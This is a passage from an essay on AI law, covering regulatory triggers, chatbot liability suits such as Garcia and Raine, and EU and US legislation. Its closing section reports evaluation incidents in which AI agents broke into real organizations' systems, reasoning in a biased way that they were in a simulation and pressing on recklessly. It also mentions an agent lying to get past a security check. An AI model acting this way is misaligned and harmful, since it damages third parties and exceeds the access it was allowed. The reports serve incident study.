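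Legislators have heard something close to the paired framing. In May 2023, Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems were like bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". He was calling them powerful but unreliable. Congress passed no general AI law afterwards, so there is no federal statute whose wording could be traced to this argument.

To show that the paired framing has changed legislation, a researcher would need more direct evidence, such as an amendment that removed a capability rule together with a sponsor's statement that the technology was only autocomplete. Drafts, committee transcripts and interviews with legislative staff could provide it. Without such evidence, the claim remains an inference, except for the laws about personhood and sentience.

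### Does denying capability make laws miss advanced AI?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the law misclassifies AI by treating it as a product, a platform or infrastructure. According to the paper, certain advanced systems now exercise power themselves by screening applicants, steering information and coordinating work with little human involvement. Regulators who see only a tool will examine each use only after the important choices about a system's design and abilities have been made. The paper would instead treat these systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It emphasizes that this classification describes what the systems do and implies nothing about consciousness.

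Their main example is the AI Act, which they criticize for sorting systems by application rather than capability. This is true of the high-risk rules but not of Article 51. Treating something as a product also doesn't force regulators to wait. An airliner is a product with no mind, and regulators require extensive tests before it carries passengers.

Whether a legislator's doubts about AI weaken regulation depends on which ability they deny. A legislator who thinks that AI understands nothing can still vote for testing powerful models, for the same reason that they would vote for testing aircraft. But one who thinks that AI cannot carry out a long plan has no reason to support a rule about models escaping control, and would probably consider a computing threshold a waste of money. If they are wrong about AI's ability to plan, the law will have a gap in its coverage of the most capable systems.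 Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' argument is sound for this kind of denial, though nobody has documented a legislature that left out a capability rule because of it.

Regulators can also learn little even when a capability rule is in force. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI Act's duties for the most capable models had applied for almost a year. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, and using them still depends on a small staff and on what companies report.

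### Does talk of advanced AI crowd out present harms?

Luccioni and LaCroix, like Bender and Hanna, fear instead that warnings about catastrophe distract from people whom ordinary systems already hurt. The EU's timetable seems to support this concern, because the Commission can now fine the makers of the most capable models, while job applicants rejected by biased software must wait until December 2027 for the high-risk rules to apply.

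The documented reasons for the delay are more mundane. Companies need technical standards to comply with the high-risk rules, but Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Many national governments were also slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. In mid-2026 the EU therefore postponed the high-risk rules by adopting an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's approval as a simplification. Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels had only given itself more time.

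The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. So the EU postponed protection against some present harms and added protection against others, in a year when the news often covered rogue AI agents.

Events in the US also count against the idea that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from all other AI harms. Of the state reports, 61% mentioned discrimination and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. New York's governor signed the ban on unsafe companion features while, according to Levy, warnings about existential risks were growing. Those warnings may even have helped, by making a governor seeking reelection want to be seen acting on AI.

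Crowding out could still happen inside an agency. If all 36 evaluators in an office are investigating break-ins, nobody is left to examine companion chatbots. Researchers could check for this by recording how many staff hours and investigations an agency devotes to each kind of harm before and after a prominent warning.

### Using several triggers at once

Legislators can combine triggers. The AI Act contains all four, and California has both a capability law and a design law. Each trigger misses different cases, so a mistake in one need not leave a system entirely unregulated. A legislature that is unsure how capable AI will be in three years can adopt a design rule that works if the skeptics are right, along with a capability rule in case they are wrong.

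Combining triggers creates more work for companies and regulators. A company may have to classify one product in several ways under several timetables, which is easier for a firm with a large legal department. Regulators need child psychologists for one rule and security engineers for another. Testing a small companion chatbot for weapons expertise would achieve nothing, so legislators can reduce the burden by tying each trigger to a duty that suits it: disclosure and safer defaults for companion apps, testing and containment for very capable models, and human review for decisions about jobs.

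### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much stronger capability law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block a risky training run. The developer of a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

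These proposals address several weaknesses in the existing laws. Evaluators inside a company could check what the company now declares about itself, and the waiting period would apply to unreleased models. None of the proposals would affect a companion app built on a small model, so they complement design rules rather than replace them.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. An established company can gain from strict rules if it can afford to comply and new competitors can't, or if its own experts define what counts as safe. Anthropic is one of very few companies that could easily staff a government evaluation program. A president with the power to block training could also use that power to favor an ally.

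The details of the law should answer this objection. A high threshold for revenue or computing power protects most newcomers, as SB 53 tries to do, though it wouldn't help a well-funded rival about to cross it. Evaluators paid by the government and barred from jobs at companies they recently inspected would be harder to capture than consultants hired by the company. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would make it riskier to block a competitor's training run for political purposes.

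Capture can also produce weak rules. The state committees that heard so much from industry mostly recommended AI literacy, risk assessments and further study, and slowing or refusing AI hardly came up. A legislator who worries about company influence should be as suspicious of a law that requires almost nothing of developers as of one proposed by a developer. Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic too, and the waiting period would most hold back whichever company was in the lead.

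## Choosing a theory of liability for harm by an AI system

Regulators mostly try to prevent harm, while liability law decides who pays after it happens. Liability law often applies to a new technology before regulation does, because an injured person can sue without waiting for a legislature. The person's lawyer has to choose a theory of liability, which is a legal reason for making the defendant pay and determines what facts the claimant must prove.

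Williams and Tobin-Miyaji can deny that chatbots understand anything and want to hold chatbot makers liable without contradicting themselves. Most theories of liability depend on what a company did and could have foreseen, and very few depend on whether its software has a mind.

### What each theory requires

| Theory | What the claimant must prove | Does the AI's intelligence or intent matter? |
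|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The AI is a product, its design made it unreasonably dangerous, and the design caused the injury | Intent doesn't. Ability can, because a safer design has to be one that would have worked. |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a hidden risk, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the injury | No |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | No |
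| Deceptive marketing | The company misled people by a statement or an omission, and somebody lost by it | Ability does, if the company advertised it |
| Responsibility for an agent's acts | The AI acted on the defendant's behalf, and the act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it | Only if the wrong itself requires intent, as fraud does |

The test for a defective design varies between US states. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. California law is more favorable to claimants. They can win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

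A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 captures the reasoning behind many negligence and design cases. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, one in 100,000 suffers a serious injury each year because of it, and each injury costs $2 million. The yearly loss is $200 million. A safeguard that halves the injuries saves $100 million, so a company that refuses to spend $20 million on it is careless. If the rate is one in 10 million, the same safeguard saves $1 million and the company may reasonably do without it. The break-even point is one injury per 500,000 users.

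This calculation depends on the injury rate, not on the chatbot's mind. Nobody has measured that rate well for severe harms such as delusions.

Intent matters for a few claims, including fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress, and usually for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Courts normally look at the intent of people at the company. An executive who knowingly ignored a danger may have acted with malice, even though the program itself is incapable of it.

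### One injury pleaded three ways

Suppose that Peter, who has bipolar disorder, comes to believe that his neighbors are controlling him through the antenna on his roof. He tells a chatbot, and over three weeks and 900 messages it agrees with him, praises his insight and discourages him from confiding in his sister. One night he climbs onto the roof to tear down the antenna, falls and breaks his back.

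The company's documents show that its testers had found that the new version of the chatbot agreed with delusional statements in 30% of test conversations, up from 8% for the old one. They also show that its engineers had built a filter that detected such conversations and switched to more cautious replies, but managers left it off because it shortened sessions. On its website, the company called the chatbot "a friend who understands you and keeps you safe".

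These facts are invented but resemble real allegations. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

**As a design defect.** Peter's lawyer argues that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous without the filter, and that the filter was a feasible alternative. Calling the chatbot a mindless product helps because it makes the case resemble one about a faulty machine. But the filter works only if software can recognize a delusion in a conversation, so a lawyer who goes further and insists that software can't interpret anything users write is also arguing that the filter wasn't feasible.

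Saying "It manipulated Peter" makes this claim more vivid, but the lawyer doesn't need it. The phrase can even weaken the claim if it draws attention to the chatbot's words, because US courts are reluctant to treat words and ideas as products.

In a **negligence** claim, the plaintiff argues that a reasonable company would have acted on its own test results. The program's mindlessness helps show that the harm was foreseeable, because a company that sells a program with no grasp of what is true should expect it to agree with false beliefs, including delusional ones. The company may reply that everybody knows a chatbot is only a machine and that sensible people don't rely on it, but that reply is weak when its own testers were studying users who might.

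Describing a chatbot's behavior as manipulation helps the plaintiff if it means a pattern that the company had seen and left in place. But it weakens the case if it suggests that the chatbot devised a plan on its own, because the company can then argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

A **deceptive marketing** claim would rest on the company's advertising, which promised understanding and safety. If the chatbot understands nothing, the first promise was false, so denying the chatbot's capability is almost the same as making the claim. The company will call "understands you" puffery, the legal term for vague praise that no reasonable customer takes literally. "Keeps you safe" is more specific, and the hidden test results contradict it. The lawyer also has to show that the advertising made a difference, which will be harder if Peter's messages show that he never believed the chatbot understood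 him. Those messages would not affect the design claim.

A failure-to-warn claim would face a similar problem, since a delusional man may not heed a warning, though his sister might have heeded one if she had seen it.

One complaint can combine both ideas: "The chatbot has no beliefs or intentions. The company trained it to prolong conversations, learned that this made it agree with delusions, and sold it anyway. The design exploited Peter's illness." On this theory, the company manipulated Peter, using the chatbot as its instrument. The complaint would be inconsistent if it alleged both that the chatbot cannot adapt to its users and that the chatbot picked each reply to suit Peter's weaknesses.

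Claimants in US federal court may plead inconsistent claims as alternatives and drop some later. However, a jury may hold the inconsistency against them, and an expert witness can't testify under oath that two contradictory claims are both true.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important US ruling on these questions concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional and real people, and had grown attached to one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they were enough to support her legal claims.

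In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, not a product. Conway allowed Garcia to use product liability to challenge the app's design, but not what the characters said, because courts generally don't count ideas, images or words as products. The alleged design flaws included the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters that stuttered and said "Uhm" like nervous people.

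For negligence, Garcia had to show that the company owed her son a duty. Florida law imposes such a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. Conway found many allegations that the defendants knew of the risk. The passages she cited include one about Google employees who had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text". That passage quotes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper famous for denying that language models mean anything, as part of the argument that harm from them was foreseeable.

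The claim of deceptive practices also survived. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people, that some presented themselves as licensed therapists, and that Sewell believed his characters were real. Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. She reasoned that Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and that the conduct was aimed at the son when his mother wasn't present, so the dismissal didn't depend on whether software can intend anything.

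The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive a chatbot's speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, since the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. Because speech expresses something, she drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform hands a decision to a language model.

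This is the one point on which the parrot argument could decide a case. If nobody means anything by a chatbot's words, there may be no speaker for the Constitution to protect. Free-speech advocates think this gets the law wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the civil liberties group FIRE, complains of "only a cursory analysis" and notes that judges have rejected similar suits over other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling is wrong. They have a point about the listener, since a reader can learn from a text or enjoy it whoever or whatever produced it.

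The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial and before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling, so the case left the question unresolved. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, but it showed other claimants how to survive a motion to dismiss by challenging the app's design rather than its words.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also alleged that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation is clever because it uses OpenAI's own product to argue that a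 safer alternative was available.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI blamed misuse. It said that Raine had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

Raine is now one of many such suits. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes Shamblin v. OpenAI, in which parents blame the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT for the suicide of their 23-year-old son. *California cases to watch in 2026* summarizes the accusation in such suits as knowingly releasing a "dangerously designed sycophantic, psychologically manipulative, addictive" chatbot. Claimants are therefore already pleading product design and manipulation together.

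On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge combined 13 of the cases, including Raine's, so that one court could handle their shared questions, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The last major step on record came in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the claimants' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No verdict in these cases has yet shown which theory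 persuades a jury.

Some suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the federal suit is going ahead. Courts can also order remedies other than money. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

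State governments have mostly chosen deception as their theory of liability. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the eight states' October lawsuits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, partly through the age rating it chose for its app and an unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. The states also accuse OpenAI of falsely calling its product "trustworthy and reliable", and treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company intended to manipulate users. Texas filed a similar suit, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

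Deception is a good theory for a government to sue under, because an attorney general can compare an advertisement with a test result and often doesn't have to prove that the chatbot made any particular person ill. The states' complaints cover both bad tax advice and agents that commit computer crimes, which fit together because the alleged lie is about the AI's reliability.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

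The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot involved C$812.02. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, customers could not apply after the trip, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference in fare.

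In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, according to the decision, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, inferred that the chatbot would then be responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". People often report this inference as Air Canada's own claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it.

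Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a loss. Rivers, the tribunal member, did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada never told him. It made no difference to him whether the words came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

The decision is final but binds no other court, and the case was easy to decide on its facts. Air Canada controlled the website, an employee had admitted that the words were misleading, and the loss was an amount shown on a receipt. Peter's lawyer can cite Moffatt against a company that blames its software, but the case won't help prove what caused a delusion.

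### Tool, speech, misuse or surprise

Companies defend themselves in four main ways, and each defense has something to it.

A court can accept that a chatbot is a mere tool and still find the company liable for harm. Some who make the comparison point out that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without harm, and that a hammer's maker isn't liable when someone uses it to attack another person. But toolmakers are liable for defects, such as a hammer's loose head. Denying that a chatbot is capable therefore does little to help a defendant, because insisting that it is only a product strengthens the case for applying product liability.

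If a court accepts the defense of protected speech, most claims about a chatbot's words fail, however careless the company was. The defense is hard to combine with the argument that the chatbot is a "mere tool", because a company can't easily claim a publisher's protection while denying any connection to the content. It is weakest against claims about age checks and session lengths, which don't depend on any particular message.

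The defense in Raine is user misuse, which is sometimes fair. A person who spends an hour getting around a chatbot's safeguards bears some responsibility, and in many states a jury can reduce damages accordingly. But companies must plan for misuse they can foresee, and it is very easy to foresee that people in distress will confide in a chatbot. The defense is stronger when the user is a criminal who hides the plan. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

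The last defense is that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. Claims about AI's abilities matter most to this defense.

All of these defendants also have a strong argument about causation. Many claimants were ill before they opened the app, and the clinical evidence that chatbots cause such illness is thin. Heavy liability might also lead companies to stop their chatbots from talking to distressed people at all, including those whom a conversation would have helped. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on Garcia, law professor Goldman raises the possibility that claimants' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". OpenAI's rapid growth suggests that this isn't close to happening, but small developers have less money for lawyers.

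### When a company says it lost control

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the parrot paper, gave an interview to the Chinese news outlet The Paper in October 2026. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, she blamed that summer's break-in at Hugging Face on OpenAI's poor security rather than on a rogue AI. She added that OpenAI's researchers had trained the models to exploit weaknesses, and that the models' behavior was the result of that training.

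Gebru feared this could lead a company whose chatbot tells a child something dangerous to argue in court that the chatbot said it and the company didn't. She wanted people to discuss design, deployment and corporate responsibility, and not to accept "the model did it by itself" as an excuse. She still considers language models stochastic parrots, and sees that as a reason to hold people responsible. When the interviewer raised a report that the US military had nearly boarded a merchant ship because of false AI-generated intelligence, Gebru blamed both companies that market such systems misleadingly and users who act on unverified output.

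Her warning is sound in principle, and California has written part of it into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the blame.

In liability cases, talk of lost control may hurt companies more than Gebru expects. Documented unpredictability makes harm more foreseeable, just as an owner whose dog has bitten three strangers should expect it to bite again. A company that publishes reports of its agents breaking into other people's networks can hardly claim that it could not foresee the next break-in. The state attorneys general who sued in October cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face, according to Bernard and Hendrix, and Iowa added a separate count about the testing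 of autonomous agents.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how generally a judge describes it. In 2026 it became easy to foresee that an agent with hacking skills may break into an outside system, but it will never be possible to foresee that a particular agent will use a particular flaw to enter a particular hospital's records on a Tuesday. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the risk broadly and companies to describe it narrowly. He cites work by Gabriel Weil and others who think that foreseeing the general risk should be enough, and warns that different judges may treat the same accident differently. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, attributes the underlying problem to the fact that developers neither program nor fully foresee what these systems do.

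Abungu argues that developers choose unpredictability when they build opaque systems for better performance, so it would be unfair to let them use that opacity to avoid liability. He proposes that courts accept in advance that autonomous agents can injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. A claimant would then easily clear the first stage of a negligence case, but would still have to prove carelessness and causation on the facts.

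"Choose" is a little strong, because nobody knows how to build a system as capable as GPT-6 Astra whose behavior an engineer can predict in detail. But companies do choose to release such unpredictable systems and give them tools and network access, which is enough for Abungu's purpose.

Using a company's disclosures against it creates an incentive to test and publish less. The law reduces this problem in two ways. A company is liable for risks it should have known about, so not having looked for them is a poor defense. US courts also generally don't let claimants use a later safety fix as proof of earlier negligence. But neither rule protects a candid report written before the injury, which is the kind the public most needs.

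### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a general way to handle a defendant's software in the many areas of law where liability depends on what somebody intended or knew. They point out that if AI programs have no intentions, a company that replaces its staff with programs might escape liability for acts that would have been unlawful if a person had done them.

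For example, a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A language model that falsely accuses a public figure of a crime doesn't know anything in this sense, so the public figure would always lose.

Ayres and Balkin would fill the gap with two old legal techniques. The law can ascribe intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can apply an objective standard, which ignores states of mind and compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do. Courts already apply both techniques to people and to corporations, which have no single mind to examine.

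Their justification is that subjective standards exist mainly to protect human freedom. If people could lose a lawsuit over every honest mistake, they would say less. On this view, society gains nothing by giving programs the benefit of the doubt, because programs have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

Ayres and Balkin compare the people behind an AI program to principals, the legal term for those on whose behalf an agent acts. A principal can be liable for what the agent did, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering it to others when it is foreseeably dangerous. The program itself would never be liable. Using an AI instead of an employee should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a company uses a program to give financial advice in a role that demands the highest loyalty from a human adviser, the company owes its clients that same loyalty.

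When an AI system invents a crime, they think it should be compared to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. The company's duties would include choosing training data carefully, testing, filtering and warning. The company could still have much to argue in its defense, as one real case shows. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

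Several scholars accept the conclusion that people should pay but question the premise. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and came up with strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they separate an AI's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct, so an agent can "intend" something in law without becoming a person. Ayres and Balkin also ascribe intentions to AI, so the two proposals differ less in practice than they appear to. But Ayres and Balkin would do so as a useful fiction, while Gervais and Nay would look at how the agent behaved. Looking at behavior seems worthwhile when an agent repeatedly lies to get past a security check.

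Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is closer to Ayres and Balkin, and calls it a fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents without principals. It is often harder to decide which principal should be liable, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to customers. Ayres and Balkin would give each company a duty that matches its role. *Garcia* is a precedent of sorts, since the Florida court let the plaintiff sue Google as the alleged supplier of a component.

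Others doubt that reasonable care is the right standard, because victims have to show what a careful company would have done, and the evidence is on the company's computers. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys an AI pay for the damage it does regardless of care or intent, as owners do when their farm animals trample a neighbor's crops. According to the post, companies would find this hard to oppose without admitting that their models can cause harm. But a company would pay the same for a given harm whether or not it had taken precautions, so it would take only those that save it money. That may be the right number of precautions if the company pays for all the damage, but no company could cover the damage from a pandemic.

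Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence for the most general AI models, noting that ordinary injury law will largely govern their development for now. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that companies design agents to obey the law. This demands much more of the agent, which must be able to work out what the law requires in a new situation. Anyone who thinks AI can't do that should expect the proposal to fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares blame and deterrence with market-driven governance and quick relief for victims, and argues that the main task is to combine them.

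### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A new EU Product Liability Directive will soon make the job easier for Peter's lawyer in Europe. EU countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which legislators wrote with physical goods in mind.

The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Peter would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a system's ability to keep learning after its sale when deciding whether it is defective. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior stays responsible for that behavior. The damage can include medically recognized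 harm to psychological health, so Peter could claim for a worsened illness as well as a broken back.

Other provisions deal with the difficulty of proving claims about a complicated program. If Peter makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it, provided Peter shows that it is likely.

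Companies still have a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict it. This defense resembles the American argument about unforeseeable behavior, and published research on sycophancy weakens both in the same way.

The directive raises a similar problem in Europe to the one that divided the claims in Garcia, because information as such is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company may argue that its false answers are like the horseradish column. Peter's lawyer would reply that the software producing the answers is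 the product, and that its tendency to agree with delusions is a defect. No court has yet decided this question under the new rules.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

### Bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle by statute much of what Garcia's lawyers had to argue about. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous condition. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive this liability. The bill could not settle the First Amendment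 question, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in the RISE Act of June 2025. It would protect developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI to serve clients, provided that the developers publish details of how their models work and where they fail. The bill relies on the most reasonable form of the "mere tool" defense, which is that professionals who know a tool's limits should be responsible for how they use it.

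Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. The RISE Act would not help the company in Peter's case, because he used the chatbot directly rather than through a professional.

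## Making and judging the case for research into model goals and behavior

Liability law can make a company pay for harm its AI system caused without anyone finding out why it happened. Preventing the next accident usually requires an explanation, and somebody has to fund the work of finding one. That work is research into model goals and behavior, which investigates what a trained model tends to pursue, why, and how to change it.

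Capability denial may make people unwilling to fund such research. The exact hypothesis is that people who think a system has nothing resembling goals will see no reason to pay for finding out what its goals are, however dangerous they think it is. A rough formula for the value of the research, V, shows why the size of the danger might not matter:

V = p × r × L,

where p is the probability that the system has a goal-like tendency that could cause harm, r is the share of that harm the research would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If p is zero, V is zero even when L is enormous. But a small doubt is enough to change the result. Someone who is 99% sure that a system has no such tendency, and who thinks research would prevent a twentieth of a $10 billion loss, should still value the research at $5 million (0.01 × 0.05 × $10 billion).

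The hypothesis holds only if all of these things are true:

- The person denies goals in particular. Denying that AI is conscious, or that it performs well, isn't enough.
- The denial covers the systems that researchers would study, including those that companies will build over the next few years.
- The person is nearly certain.
- The person sees no other use for the research, such as making chatbots less sycophantic.
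- The denial causes the unwillingness to pay. Somebody who dislikes technology companies might refuse to fund the research and also doubt that software has goals, without either view producing the other.

### Why Anthropic's models entered real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its models. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three more incidents. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4, from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

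In September, Anthropic published a long assessment of its three incidents and a fourth it had since found. In each, testers had given a Claude model an exercise against a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run and got into real organizations' systems.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, so the company concluded that they had attacked real systems by mistake. In September it withdrew that conclusion and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

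In the meantime, the researchers had read the reasoning that the models wrote before each action, questioned the models at various points in the transcripts, examined their internal activity, and rerun them from chosen moments after changing the evidence they were given. The reruns don't rely on a model's account of itself, but Anthropic's staff have less experience interpreting them.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that could recognize a real system but seldom did so while working on its task. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated evidence as real in its written reasoning after only about 1% of its actions.

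To test whether a mistaken belief had caused the intrusion, the researchers reran the model from just before it committed to its harmful plan, adding signs that the setting was real. The share of reruns in which the model's reasoning allowed that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had caused the intrusion, correcting it should have made the intrusion rarer, so this is good evidence against Anthropic's first explanation.

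Anthropic identified two problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could do harm. The company found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realized its target was real, but it continued in most reruns from that point, so it may have stopped by chance.

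The researchers found no single cause in the models' training, but one likely contributor was the lack of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't do what it was asked. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with such tasks and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8.

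### What a mechanical and a goal-based account predict

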